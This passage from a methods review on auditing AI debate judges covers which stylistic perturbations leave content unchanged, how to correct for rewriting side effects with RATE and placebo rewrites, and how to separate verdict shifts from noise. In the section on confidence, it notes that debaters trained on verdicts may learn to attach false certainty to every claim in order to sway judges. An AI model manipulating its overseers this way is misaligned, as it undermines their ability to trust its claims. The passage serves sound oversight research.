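It is harder to argue that elaboration leaves the content unchanged in a debate. The annotators of scientific sentences had the evidence in front of them, but the judge of the bridge debate has not read the inspection report. If A writes "the north girder, the beam that carries most of the load", the judge learns something relevant to whether the bridge must close. Even a description irrelevant to safety might suggest that A knows the report well. The dissenting annotator's reading looks more reasonable here than for a sentence about aerosols.

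Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes a tool that applies one small change at a time to a text, from a catalogue of 68. The tool's "padding" changes add quotation marks, spaces or blank lines at the beginning and end of a text, while its wordier rewrites are classed as paraphrasing. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared texts before and after the changes and rated every padded version as having the same meaning. This result and the earlier ones can both be right, because the model compared overall meaning, whereas Chen and colleagues' annotators looked for claims that went beyond the evidence. The ratings also came from a single model and only six original texts. An auditor who reads that padding is safe should find out what the padding consisted of.

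### Jargon, hedges, confidence and emotion

Liu and colleagues describe the bias towards jargon as a tendency to find technical language more credible even when it adds no information. A perturbation meant to test this bias must therefore add no information, but near-synonyms often change the content. For example, rewriting A's sentence as "A 4 mm linear discontinuity in the north longitudinal member" makes the claim vaguer, because "discontinuity" covers other flaws besides cracks. A term unfamiliar to the judge may also fail to convey the information at all. A person with relevant expertise should check that each technical term means the same as the plain one.

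Removing a hedge is a clearer case. Compare:

> The report suggests that the crack may be growing.

> The report shows that the crack is growing.

The second version commits A to much more, but a reader looking for added material might pass it as a change of style because it is shorter and introduces no new topic. Chen and colleagues warned their annotators that deleting "may" strengthens a claim without adding a word. A majority of the annotators judged 48 of 58 hedge removals to be overstatements, along with 49 of 51 edits that added intensifiers such as "substantially" or "consistently". Chen and colleagues had originally planned to use adding hedges as a neutral edit, but dropped it when they realised that it also changes how firmly a sentence commits to its claim.

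In a debate, the edit can shift the correct verdict in either direction. If B says nothing about whether the crack is growing, A's bolder claim goes unanswered and strengthens A's case. But B may have written, "The report only suggests this." The auditor leaves B's text unchanged, so after the edit B's reply exposes a false statement by A, and a judge would be right to turn against A.

A hedge matters less when neither debater disputes the claim it qualifies. If both accept that the crack is growing and argue only about whether the law then requires closure, "may be growing" and "is growing" should lead to the same verdict. An auditor could remove hedges only in debates of this kind, but would have to read every debate to find out which claims are in dispute, and the audit would cover a narrow set of cases.

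Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, draw the line between style and content in a different place. They gave a language model the methods and results of machine learning papers and had it write abstracts as 30 personas, including a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" and several famous researchers. A second model compared each abstract with the original and picked the one that made stronger claims. The most assertive persona won 94% of its comparisons and the most cautious won 14%.

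Qiu and colleagues call this difference rhetorical style because the underlying results are the same. But by their definition, a stronger style generalises the findings to more situations, and a weaker one states limitations and prerequisites. Under Chen and colleagues' criterion, those are changes of content. Qiu and colleagues' classification suits their aim of measuring how boldly researchers describe a given set of results. It would not suit an audit of debate judges, because the personas would change what each side claims about the evidence.

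An expression of confidence can also be about the speaker. "I am certain that the report records a 4 mm crack" makes a claim about A's state of mind, whereas "the report clearly shows a dangerous crack" makes a bolder claim about the bridge, which is unsuitable for the same reason as a removed hedge. A statement of personal certainty is neutral only if the judge can learn nothing from it about whether A is right.

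Changing the emotional tone can also change the content. "Alarmingly, the report records a 4 mm crack" implies that the crack is serious, which may be exactly what B disputes. "Think of the families who cross this bridge every day" draws attention to the possible harm, which is relevant if the judge has to decide whether the bridge should close, but not if the question is what the report requires. Tran's model checker tended to treat an added emotional opening or persona as a change to the message, and Tran considers that reasonable. The auditor needs wording that expresses only feeling, such as "I feel strongly about this", though even that could be evidence if the speaker's feelings tend to match the facts.

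### Should the verdict stay the same?

The case for treating a verdict shift as a fault can be written as a short argument:

1. The judge's task is to give the verdict that is correct under its criterion.
2. The perturbation leaves the correct verdict unchanged.
3. A judge that does the task well will reach the same verdict on both versions.
4. So if the perturbation moves the verdicts, the judge is at fault.

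The first two premises imply that when a judge gives different verdicts on the two versions, at least one verdict is wrong. Showing that the judge is biased towards a style also requires the third premise, which assumes that a good judge can follow the argument equally well in either form.

Every debate judge has limited time or ability to some extent, and so may not be able to check a whole argument before having to decide. Bullets can separate a claim from the evidence for it, which lets the judge check more of the argument. If the judge then changes a wrong verdict to a right one, the layout has helped.

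An auditor who knows the correct answers can test this objection. A preference for bullets helps whichever side uses them, whereas easier checking should help a sound argument and harm an unsound one by making its flaws more visible. The following invented figures show the change, in percentage points, in the bulleted side's chance of winning.

| What bullets do | Correct side has bullets | Wrong side has bullets | Average |
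|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the judge's taste | +4 | +4 | 4 |
| Make arguments easier to check | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Both | +10 | −2 | 4 |

If the auditor perturbs the correct and wrong sides equally often, the effects of easier checking cancel out and the average shows only the 4 points due to taste. This holds only if easier checking helps sound arguments as much as it hurts unsound ones. If bullets raised a sound argument's chance of winning by 6 points but lowered an unsound one's by only 2, the average would be 2 points even for a judge with no taste for bullets. The auditor should report the shifts for correct and wrong sides separately. In the last row of the table, bullets improve the judge's accuracy whichever side uses them, which the average of 4 does not show.

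Clear layout may also make a bad argument more convincing. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) discusses a system in which several AI agents debate an evaluation before settling on it, and the debate made the judgments less robust. One suggested reason is that agents that write in a more structured way or a more dominant tone persuade the others with plausible fallacies. The paper supports this explanation with selected cases, so it remains a conjecture. A developer who wants the benefit of clear layout can give both sides the same layout, which makes the judge's task easier without giving either debater an advantage from formatting.

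Confidence raises an objection to the second premise instead. Suppose that a judge has no idea whether A is right about some claim, and puts the chance at 50%. In the past, A has said "I am certain" about 80% of its correct claims and 20% of its incorrect ones. When A says it again, the chance that the claim is correct rises to

> (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

A judge that ignored the phrase would discard good evidence. The phrase would not be content-neutral, because it could change the verdict a careful reader should reach.

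The phrase is useful evidence only to the extent that A uses it honestly, and training on verdicts undermines that honesty. If "I am certain" wins votes, A will learn to attach it to every claim. The 80% and 20% both become 100%, and the same calculation returns the judge to 50%. This can also happen without training. Carro and colleagues instructed each AI debater in their experiments to use "persuasive rhetoric", reminded it that winning was the primary objective, and forbade it to concede, which gave it little reason to admit doubt.

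Debater A could still have a reason to be honest about its confidence if false confidence made it more likely to lose. An opponent might point out that A was certain about something untrue, and a judge might then trust A less. This keeps debaters honest only if opponents catch such errors often enough and judges penalise them heavily enough, and it would be unwise to assume that both are true.

Qiu and colleagues note that bold language in scientific writing may reflect either strong results or mere style. They scored the rhetorical strength of 8,485 papers submitted to a machine learning conference between 2017 and 2025, and found that it rose sharply after 2023. Recent papers with higher scores also showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, and Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to such assistance. If they are right, a bold abstract is now weaker evidence of strong results than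 it used to be, though they did not measure this directly.

An auditor can use a sample of unaltered debates with known answers to check whether confident claims are more often correct than others in the debates the judge will see. If they are no more reliable, adding "I am certain" is a fair perturbation. Otherwise, a judge that responds to the phrase is using real evidence and cannot tell that the auditor inserted it.

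### Why a judge's stability cannot show that an edit is neutral

An audit cannot detect sensitivity to presentation if the judge's own verdicts determine which rewrites count as neutral. Suppose an auditor prepares 100 rewrites and the judge changes its verdict on 20 of them. If the auditor concludes that those 20 must have altered the content and discards them, the flip rate on the remaining 80 will be zero, as it would be for any judge, however biased.

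Wu and colleagues ran a similar check on their added sentences. They define a sentence as content-neutral if it does not reveal, support, contradict or otherwise change the correct answer. To test their sentences against this definition, they gave statistics questions to 26 language models and collected 30 answers to each question with added context and 30 without. The difference in the number of correct answers centred near zero for all the models, so the additions did not systematically help or mislead them.

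The check is only partly circular, because it uses average accuracy, while the study's main measure is how much a model's answers to each question vary. But opposite effects can cancel out in an average, so a sentence that gives away an answer and another that misleads the model could both go unnoticed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not prove that every addition is neutral. The check would be worse in a debate audit, because the average effect on the verdict is what the auditor wants to measure.

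Using a different model as the checker removes the direct circularity, but both models may miss the same changes. In an early version of their procedure, Chen and colleagues kept a strengthened sentence only if a checking model classified it as claiming more than the original. The model rejected all 12 verified edits that made a claim firmer, acknowledging each change in its notes but dismissing it as unimportant. In a later version, they recorded the model's verdicts without acting on them. It detected 24.1% of the edits that made a claim broader and only 8.8% of those that made it firmer.

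A checker that misses how removing a hedge strengthens a claim would certify many such edits as neutral. A judge with the same weakness would then pass the audit, while a better judge that detected the stronger claims and changed its verdict would look biased. Chen and colleagues therefore left the decision to people and used separate model families to write, check and judge the texts. If the judges are people, the auditor should recruit different people as annotators. It also helps to ask annotators what each version claims rather than which side should win, since the style under test could sway their choice of winner as easily as it sways the judge's.

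### Grading the perturbations

These grades assume that the judge has to decide which answer the arguments support. Auditors can still use the unsuitable edits to test whether a judge responds when the content changes.

| Perturbation | Grade | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Safe | Keep linking words such as "unless", and do not highlight favourable facts |
| Word order | Safe | Move phrases, but do not change which clause is the main one |
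| Formal register | Safe | Avoid verbs that add a claim, such as "confirms" |
| Padding | Conditional | Filter out phrases such as "as is well known", and have people check the rest |
| Jargon | Conditional | The term must mean the same as the plain word, and the judge must understand it |
| Speaker's confidence ("I am certain") | Conditional | Confident claims must be no more reliable than others in unaltered debates |
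| Emotional tone | Conditional | The wording must not assess the facts or raise a new consideration |
| Elaboration | Unsuitable | Annotators disagree about it, and added detail may be evidence |
| Removed hedges | Unsuitable | The claim becomes stronger |
| Confidence in the claim itself ("clearly shows") | Unsuitable | The claim becomes stronger |

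## Producing the altered versions and correcting for rewriting errors

An audit may need several hundred altered speeches. An auditor can produce them by applying a fixed rule, adding text around the original speech, or having a language model or a person rewrite it. Each method can change more than the feature under test. For example, if the step that puts A's speech into bullets also corrects the spelling, the judge may be responding to the spelling rather than the bullets.

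### Rules, added text, models and people

A rule makes the same change everywhere, such as stripping out markdown or expanding "can't" to "cannot". It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it ignores context. A rule that replaces "about" with the more formal "approximately" turns "the report is about the bridge" into nonsense. Other errors are harder to spot because the result still reads well. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) used rules to swap the social groups named in online comments. Swapping the group in a comment about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple produces a different accusation. Two language models checked the results, and both accepted only 13% of the swaps in one set and 29% in another.

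Adding text to a reply leaves its original words unchanged. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges that label chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. The researchers placed one of nine fixed passages before or after each reply, and a program confirmed that the reply itself was byte-for-byte identical in all 2,700 altered versions. For most of the judges, they also scored the unaltered replies repeatedly as a baseline. Two people checked a sample, though one was an author and the other saw only 40 of the 145 items. They found the content unchanged every time and confirmed that 90 of 100 changed verdicts were errors by the judge. The other ten came from wrong labels in the source data.

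The typical error of this design is that the added words make a claim of their own. In the bridge debate, "a certified engineer took these measurements" adds evidence, while "I have thought carefully about this question" adds nothing about the bridge. Zhou and colleagues therefore separated passages that only set a tone from passages that also made a claim a reader could dispute. On the two most affected judges, the second kind changed about three times as many correct verdicts. Adding words also can't turn prose into bullets or make an existing sentence formal, and it always makes the text longer. Zhou and colleagues did not vary the length or position of their passages, so they cannot tell how much either affected the verdicts.

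A language model can change almost any feature of a text, but it tends to change others at the same time. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats model rewrites as approximations of a perfect counterfactual text, which it considers unattainable. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. When a text was itself a question, the model often answered it instead of rewriting it.

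Klein limited such side effects by having a model propose replacements for particular phrases in product reviews. A program then applied them by exact match and rejected any edit that changed more than 35% of the words. This left the rest of each review unchanged, but the replacements could still alter the meaning. For example, removing the first person from "the worst movie I have ever seen" gave "the worst movie ever seen", which is a broader claim.

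People handle context better than rules, but they are slow, edit freely and sometimes fail to make the intended change. One of Klein's datasets contains restaurant reviews that crowd workers had edited to reverse the opinion of the food while keeping the opinion of the service. Both checking models accepted only 41% of these edits, compared with 93% of the biographies in which a model had swapped the subject's gender. Changing pronouns and a first name is a much easier task, so this gap doesn't show that people are worse editors.

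### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), corrects for a rewriter's side effects without requiring anyone to list them. Suppose that A's speech is in plain paragraphs and contains typos. The auditor asks a model to put it into bullets, and the model fixes the typos as well. The auditor then asks the same model to turn the bulleted version back into paragraphs. With invented figures, the results might be:

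| A's speech | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Original: paragraphs, typos | 50% |
| Rewrite: bullets, no typos | 60% |
| Rewrite of the rewrite: paragraphs, no typos | 56% |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that bullets are worth 10 points. Comparing the two rewrites, neither of which has typos, gives only 4 points. The other 6 came from the corrected spelling. If the original already has bullets, the auditor removes them first, then restores them, and again compares the two rewrites.

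Write S(t) for A's chance of winning with text t, and bullet(t) and plain(t) for the model's rewrites of t. The estimate from each text is

> plain original: S(bullet(t)) − S(plain(bullet(t)))

> bulleted original: S(bullet(plain(t))) − S(plain(t))

The average over plain originals estimates the effect of bullets on texts that lacked them, and the average over bulleted originals estimates the effect on texts that had them. Reber and colleagues combine the two into an overall estimate, weighting each average by the number of texts behind it.

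Their proof that this works rests on two assumptions. One is that the side effects do not depend on the direction of rewriting, so the model must be as likely to fix typos when it adds bullets as when it removes them. The other is that the side effects are additive: fixing the typos must change the score by the same amount whether or not the text has bullets. The score can then be written as a sum,

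> S = g(w, z) + h(e)

where w is 1 for bullets and 0 for paragraphs, z is everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and e is everything it may alter, such as the spelling. If e′ is the spelling after the first rewrite and e″ the spelling after the second, a plain original gives

> [g(1, z) + h(e′)] − [g(0, z) + h(e″)]

The assumption about direction implies that e′ and e″ have the same distribution, so h(e′) and h(e″) have the same average and cancel over many texts. That leaves g(1, z) − g(0, z), the effect of the bullets. This effect is the same at the original's spelling as at the corrected spelling, by additivity.

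Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient for the method to work, but do not claim that real rewriters always meet them. They add that the result extends easily from scoring single texts to comparing two responses, which is closer to what a debate judge does.

### Tests where the answer is known

In the experiment with typos and vowels, starting a review with a vowel should have about zero effect on its score, so any other estimate is an error. One review began with "It", had typos in about 30% of its words, and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with "It" again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Across the whole dataset,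 the error from using a single rewrite grew as the researchers added more typos, while the RATE estimate, which compares two rewrites, stayed near zero.

A second test measured the effect of length on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, which should be small. Reber and colleagues assembled sets of about 9,000 reviews. Across the sets, the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among negative ones. A simple comparison of average scores closely followed this artificial pattern. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, but the estimate from a single rewrite fell further below zero as the pattern grew stronger, while RATE's estimate did not change. The second rewrite made less difference here than in the test with typos.

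Another test used RATE to estimate the effect of helpfulness on a reward model's scores while making helpful answers in the dataset more or less complex. This effect should be well above zero. RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant as the complexity changed. The true effect is unknown, so the test shows that the estimate is stable but not that it is correct.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost roughly $60 with GPT-4o, so an auditor can afford the second rewrite.

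### Why length is harder

Lengthening a text tends to add facts and shortening it tends to remove them, which violates the assumption about direction. Suppose that extra words alone are worth 1 point to A, that lengthening adds a fact worth 3 points, and that shortening drops a fact worth 2. If A's speech starts out short, the auditor compares the lengthened version with that version after it is shortened again, which has lost a fact, and finds 1 + 2 = 3 points instead of the 1 point for length alone. If the speech starts out long, the auditor compares the shortened version with that version after it is lengthened again, which has gained a fact, and finds 1 + 3 = 4 points instead of 1.

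Reber and colleagues print the openings of eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer forum, with their rewrites for length. One short answer opens with the claim that wrapping things in foil "will definitely" stop the sun from heating them. After the model lengthened the answer and then shortened it again, the opening made the weaker claim that foil "can" do this and added the reason that foil reflects the sun. The reward model's score rose from 0.079 to 0.104.

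The scores for these eight answers also show how much the correction can matter. When the original is compared with a rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by an average of 0.019. When the two rewrites are compared with each other, the longer version scores higher five times, and its average advantage is 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length, but most of the apparent preference for longer text in this sample came from the rewriting itself.

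Facts that survive only in the longer version would probably raise its score, so this failure would tend to make RATE exaggerate the effect of length. It is therefore unlikely to explain why Reber and colleagues found smaller effects of length than the simple comparison gave.

Direction may also matter for features other than length. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two language models grade rewrites from 1 to 10. Given only an instruction to add or remove a feature, the rewriter averaged 9.38 for adding and 7.97 for removing with one grader, and 9.44 and 8.43 with the other. The paper's own method, evidence-guided rewriting, narrowed the gap to about 0.3 points with both graders. The grades do not show which errors the rewriter made, but a rewriter that does worse in one direction is unlikely to have the same side effects in both.

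To test sensitivity to length, the auditor can pad the text only with wordier grammar, as Chen and colleagues' definition requires, and compare the facts in the two rewrites before using them. The auditor should discard pairs whose facts differ, no matter how many times the model has rewritten them.

### Additivity and yes-or-no verdicts

The effects of separate changes on the chance of winning can't always be added together, because the chance can't go above 100%. Suppose that bullets raise the log-odds of a win for A by 0.4 and that fixing the typos raises them by 1.0. If A starts at 50% with typos, bullets raise its chance to 60%, a gain of 10 points. With the typos fixed, A starts at 73% and bullets raise its chance to 80%, a gain of 7 points. RATE would report 7 points, which is too low for A's original speech.

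The 7 points still measure the effect of bullets on text that has passed through the rewriter, as long as the side effects do not depend on direction, because both rewrites then have the same mix of spelling and polish. Additivity is needed only to apply that result to the originals. If it fails, this may matter little for an audit of AI debaters, since their text is usually clean to begin with.

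Where the difference matters, the auditor can do the subtraction in log-odds, provided the judge reports a probability or votes often enough for the auditor to estimate one. With only a single verdict, the estimated probability is either 0 or 1, which has no finite log-odds, so the auditor has to average over many debates or fit a logistic regression to all of the verdicts together.

### Placebo rewrites

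A placebo rewrite is a simpler way to put both versions through the same process. The auditor has the model rewrite A's plain speech twice, using prompts that differ only in whether they ask for bullets or plain paragraphs, and compares the two results. Each version has been rewritten once, so if the model tends to fix typos, that should affect both.

The weakness is that a model may copy out a speech that already meets the request, typos included. RATE avoids this because each of its steps requires a real change. The auditor can measure the placebo's effect by comparing the judge's verdicts on the placebo and on the original. If they differ by more than chance, the rewriter's side effects are influencing the judge. Reber and colleagues ran a similar check by changing the sentiment of texts and then changing it back. The reward model scored the final versions visibly differently from the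 originals, although the sentiment was supposed to be the same.

A placebo should also change about as much text as the perturbation. Klein tested concept probes, small classifiers that detect a concept such as sentiment from a language model's internal activity, with placebo edits that should not affect their scores. Replacing neutral words with synonyms typically moved a probe's score by 1% to 6% of the distance between the two classes. After training on data in which the first person was associated with negative reviews, the most accurate sentiment probes on one model moved by 11% to 22% when the first person was added or removed. In the restaurant reviews, however, the synonym swaps changed less text than the crowd workers' edits, so they could not show how much of the response was due to heavier editing in general.

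The auditor can also do without an original, as Qiu and colleagues did with their abstracts. For a debate, the auditor could list A's claims and have a model write one plain speech and one formal speech from the list. Anyone can then check both speeches against the list, although the speeches may still emphasise different claims.

### Checking the pairs

Chen and colleagues used separate models to write, verify and judge their texts. They ran automatic checks on facts, tone and length before any annotator read an edit, and these checks rejected 24.2% of the candidates, mostly for length. A debate auditor can also run automatic checks first, but should not let them make the final decision, because model checkers often disagree.

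Klein had two models check the same pairs in random order, without telling them which text was the edit or what it was supposed to change. Their agreement, measured as kappa, ranged from 0.06 to 0.55 across datasets and types of edit. Kappa is 0 when two checkers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On synonym swaps in biographies, one model accepted 97% of the pairs and the other 60%. They agreed on about 63% of the pairs, compared with about 59% expected by chance. The stricter model often reported that a swap had made the text less fluent or changed its meaning.

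Klein then compared the checkers with people's labels on 529 pairs of restaurant reviews. The more lenient model agreed with the majority of five workers 92% of the time, about as often as a single worker agreed with the rest. Accepting a pair only if both models approved raised the share of correct pairs from 83% to 94%, but it also rejected half of the correct pairs, so an auditor using such a filter needs to start with many more debates.

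Klein tested the filter by planting errors in edits that both models had already accepted. Both models approved at most 10% of the texts with a reversed opinion, a changed occupation or garbled words. One model approved 58% to 68% of the edits that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker, though the stricter model caught most of these. Both models approved 52% to 88% of the changes to minor facts, partly because Klein's rule allowed small changes of meaning. But a small fact, such as whether a crack measures 3 mm or 4 mm, can decide a debate. The auditor should therefore have the checker compare every number, name and condition instead of asking whether the overall meaning is the same.

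Filtering can also leave an unrepresentative set of texts. Klein's rewriter often declined to add the first person to reviews that had no natural place for it, so the results provide little evidence about such reviews. The auditor should report how many pairs the checks removed and give the verdict shift with and without those pairs. When Klein repeated the analysis under five levels of filtering, from none to requiring approval by both models, the ranking of the probes hardly changed, and the size of the effects changed noticeably only for the restaurant reviews. But if a shift of 4 points fell to 1 point after filtering, the auditor would have to find out whether the rejected rewrites had changed the arguments or the remaining debates were unusual.

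Standard measures of text similarity are a poor substitute for these checks. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) compared several measures with people's ratings of how well a rewrite preserved the content. On existing datasets, the similarity measures did about as well as a prompted language model, but Pauli and colleagues suspected this was because successful rewrites in those datasets happened to stay close to the original wording. They built a test set of 500 rewrites, with two versions of each original. One changed the style a great deal and kept the content, and the other stayed closer to the original wording but contained a deliberate error.

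| Measure | Correlation with people, existing datasets | Correlation with people, new test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared words and phrases) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word meanings) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT (trained similarity score) | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B, told the intended change of style | 0.64 | 0.82 |

In one example, a cheerful rewrite of "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" kept most of the words but replaced the Brazilian president with the Brazilian first lady. The test set deliberately pairs errors with wording close to the original, so similarity measures look worse on it than they would on an ordinary sample. An auditor faces the same difficulty, though, because removing a "may" changes a claim's meaning but alters far fewer words than a good formal rewrite does.

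Llama's 0.82 is encouraging, but it was measured on planted errors that swapped, omitted or invented information. The AI judges that Chen and colleagues tested missed most edits that made a claim firmer, and Klein's more lenient checker had similar trouble with the strength of opinions. A language model is therefore useful for finding wrong facts, but people still have to check how strongly each version states its claims.

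### When opponents quote each other

Debates add a difficulty that single answers do not have. Carro and colleagues told each debater to point out flaws in its opponent's arguments and to counter the opponent's critiques, over three rounds. Almost any speech may therefore refer to an earlier one. Suppose that B writes:

> My opponent tells us that "the report records a 4 mm crack", but not that the crack is growing.

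If the auditor makes A's speech more formal, so that it reads "the presence of a crack, measuring 4 mm", B's quotation of the original wording will look invented. A judge who marks B down for this will seem to prefer formal language.

If B quotes A exactly, a program can replace the quoted words with A's new ones. A person has to handle remarks such as "my opponent's second bullet point", and the auditor may have to drop a debate in which B comments on A's style. The last speech is the safest to alter because nobody replies to it. The guidelines in *Fine-tuning with HED-IT* (2024) similarly recommend that people editing dialogues add turns only at the beginning or end, because adding one in the middle requires understanding what comes before and after it. For a change of style, the beginning is less safe than the end, since every later speech may refer back to it. But a test that alters only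 closing speeches measures the effect of style only in closing speeches.

*Transferable Persona-Grounded Dialogues via Grounded Minimal Edits* (2021) treats a reply as depending on the dialogue so far, a chosen concept, and everything else that went into writing it. It defines a minimal edit as one that changes the concept and keeps the other two fixed. An ideal edit still fits the turns before it, but the definition places no condition on the turns after it, where the trouble with quotations arises.

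A model asked to rewrite the whole transcript at once would have all the cross-references available, but it might mix up the speakers' points. *Discourse Coherence and Response-Guided Context Rewriting for Multi-Party Dialogue Generation* (2026) describes such a failure in a conversation with two overlapping threads. One speaker meant that a laptop would work without its touch-screen driver, but the rewritten turn mentioned a "hardware-driver tool", which misled the model that wrote the next reply. This single case gives no error rate. An auditor can reduce the risk by showing the rewriter the full debate but accepting changes to only one speech.

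Mismatched replies may not matter much if the judge gives later speeches little weight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared verdicts on full debates with verdicts on the opening speeches alone. The two verdicts agreed on 94.1% to 99.2% of questions, depending on the models. For judges like these, an auditor could avoid the problem by testing openings without replies. However, about 1% to 6% of verdicts did change, which is about the size of the shifts an auditor may be looking for, and a false quotation could distort the verdict more than a missing speech.

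### Editing the transcript or running the debate again

Instead of repairing B's replies, the auditor can have the debaters write everything after the altered speech again. Let B(a) stand for a new set of replies to A's speech a. To keep the notation simple, suppose that A speaks only once. The two designs measure

> edited transcript: P(a′, b) − P(a, b)

> regenerated debate: P(a′, B(a′)) − P(a, B(a))

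The regenerated design also needs new replies to the unaltered speech. Debaters write something different on every run, so comparing B's old replies to the unaltered speech with its new replies to the altered one would mix the effect of style with ordinary variation in the arguments. The auditor should regenerate the replies to each version several times and average the results.

Work on stories shows the same trade-off between fit and faithfulness. *Back to the Future* (2020) changed an event in the middle of a story and had several systems adapt the ending. People rated one system's freely written endings 1.8 for coherence with the new event, but these endings strayed from the originals. Another system's endings stayed close to the originals but scored only 1.23. The paper's own method scored 1.66 and preserved more of the original endings than the free rewrites did. In a debate, a similar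 compromise would be to change only the sentences in B's reply that no longer fit.

The edited and regenerated designs can give very different results without either being wrong. Suppose jargon raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 56% when B's replies stay fixed. When B can reply afresh, it explains that the jargon hides a simple point, and A's chance is only 51%. The edited design measures the 6-point shift in the judge's verdict, while the regenerated design measures the 1-point gain A gets from using jargon against an opponent who can respond. The regenerated figure could also be larger, because the jargon may confuse B and lead it to argue badly. A judge who then votes for A may be responding correctly to B's weaker case.

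Residual sensitivity therefore has to be measured on the edited transcript, where the arguments stay the same. The regenerated debate measures how much a debater gains by adopting the style, including any effect on its opponent's arguments. Liu and colleagues used an intermediate design that regenerated only the manipulated side's speeches, so the opponent could not respond to the new style, but the manipulated side's arguments could change along with its presentation.

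## Separating real shifts from chance, and showing that a shift is small

In the hypothetical audit of 200 debates, 26 verdicts moved towards the side with the bullets and 10 moved away from it. Some of those 36 verdicts would have changed even if the text had stayed the same. The auditor has to estimate how many, and judge whether chance alone could plausibly explain the 26 to 10 split. If the shift looks small, the auditor must also check whether the audit was large enough to show that it is small.

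### The repeat baseline

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Setting the temperature parameter to zero removes this randomness, but the same prompt can still produce different answers because of how the provider's servers process it. To measure this variation, the auditor shows the judge each debate twice, unchanged, in separate sessions. If 12% of the verdicts change, most of the 18% flip rate in the bullet test is noise, and only about 6 percentage points could be due to the bullets.

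Even a judge that usually picks the same winner can flip often. If A has a 90% chance of winning with or without the bullets, the judge picks different winners for the two copies in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs.

The excess over the repeat baseline has a simple meaning. Let p be A's chance of winning the copy in which A has the bullets, and q its chance in the copy in which B has them. For one debate,

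> flip rate between the copies = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

> average repeat baseline of the copies = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

> difference = (p − q)²

The auditor has to judge each copy twice for this, which takes four verdicts per debate. Because the gap is squared, debates in which bullets help and debates in which they hurt both add to the excess. An excess of 6 points corresponds to a typical gap of √0.06, or 24 points, between the copies, which is 12 points per perturbation. The average shift was only 4 points. If bullets had the same effect in every debate, that shift would put the copies 8 points apart and add 0.08², or 0.6 points, to the flip rate. The excess is therefore weak evidence that the effect varies a lot between debates. With 200 debates, the 6 points are uncertain by about 7 in either direction, so confirming this would take a larger audit.

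Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used a repeat baseline to study the effect of upgrading an AI judge of research proposals. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 27.3% of the proposals in the top-rated 30% changed. But when GPT-5.5 scored the same 220 proposals twice, 18.2% of its top group changed, so repeating the scoring with the same model produced two thirds as much change as the upgrade.

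The verdict shift needs no such subtraction because chance flips tend to cancel out, but they do make the shift less certain. A baseline of 12% means about 24 chance flips in 200 debates, and these could easily split 16 to 8, which would look like a shift of 2 points.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) uses this baseline to audit 25 AI judges on 880 items in four tasks. Each judge received two versions of its instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and saw each version twice. The score is the judge's agreement across the two wordings minus its agreement with itself on identical prompts. The text to be judged stayed the same, so the results do not measure sensitivity to a debater's presentation, but the same method can be used to measure it.

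Rewording added 18.1 percentage points of disagreement when the judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five. It added 5.7 points when they checked facts, 4.5 when they chose between two chatbot answers, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that showing these figures to be above zero proves little, because the expected figure is a squared gap, which is positive whenever the wording changes the judge's probabilities at all. They therefore compared the figures with a threshold of 2 points.

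They also found that a noisy judge can look insensitive. If a judge always picks A under one wording and always picks B under the other, the squared gap is 1. If random errors make it follow each preference only 80% of the time, its chances of picking A become 80% and 20%, and the squared gap falls to 0.36. This happened in practice with Claude Haiku 4.5. When the researchers sent the coherence items directly to the model, it agreed with itself 99.8% of the time, and rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 points. When they sent the same items in batches through an agent harness (software that runs the model as an agent), self-agreement fell to 68.4%, and rewording appeared to lower agreement by only 12.4 points. They decided not to interpret results with self-agreement below 90%.

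The verdict shift also shrinks, but less steeply. In the imaginary case, the gap between the two chances falls from 100 points to 60. A debiasing step that only made a judge more erratic would therefore seem to reduce its bias. Reporting the repeat baseline before and after debiasing lets readers check for this.

### Consistent judges can still be biased

A low repeat baseline is not evidence that presentation has no effect on the verdict. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, using roughly 541,000 judgments. They measured retest reliability, which is 1 when a judge always gives the same verdict on a repeated input, and order bias, which is how far the share of verdicts for the answer shown first is from 50%. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders.

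Two judges had retest reliability above 0.95 but also an order bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for reliability and 0.192 for order bias, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and 0.125. Reliability is high in such cases partly because the bias is so consistent. A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict each time a prompt was repeated.

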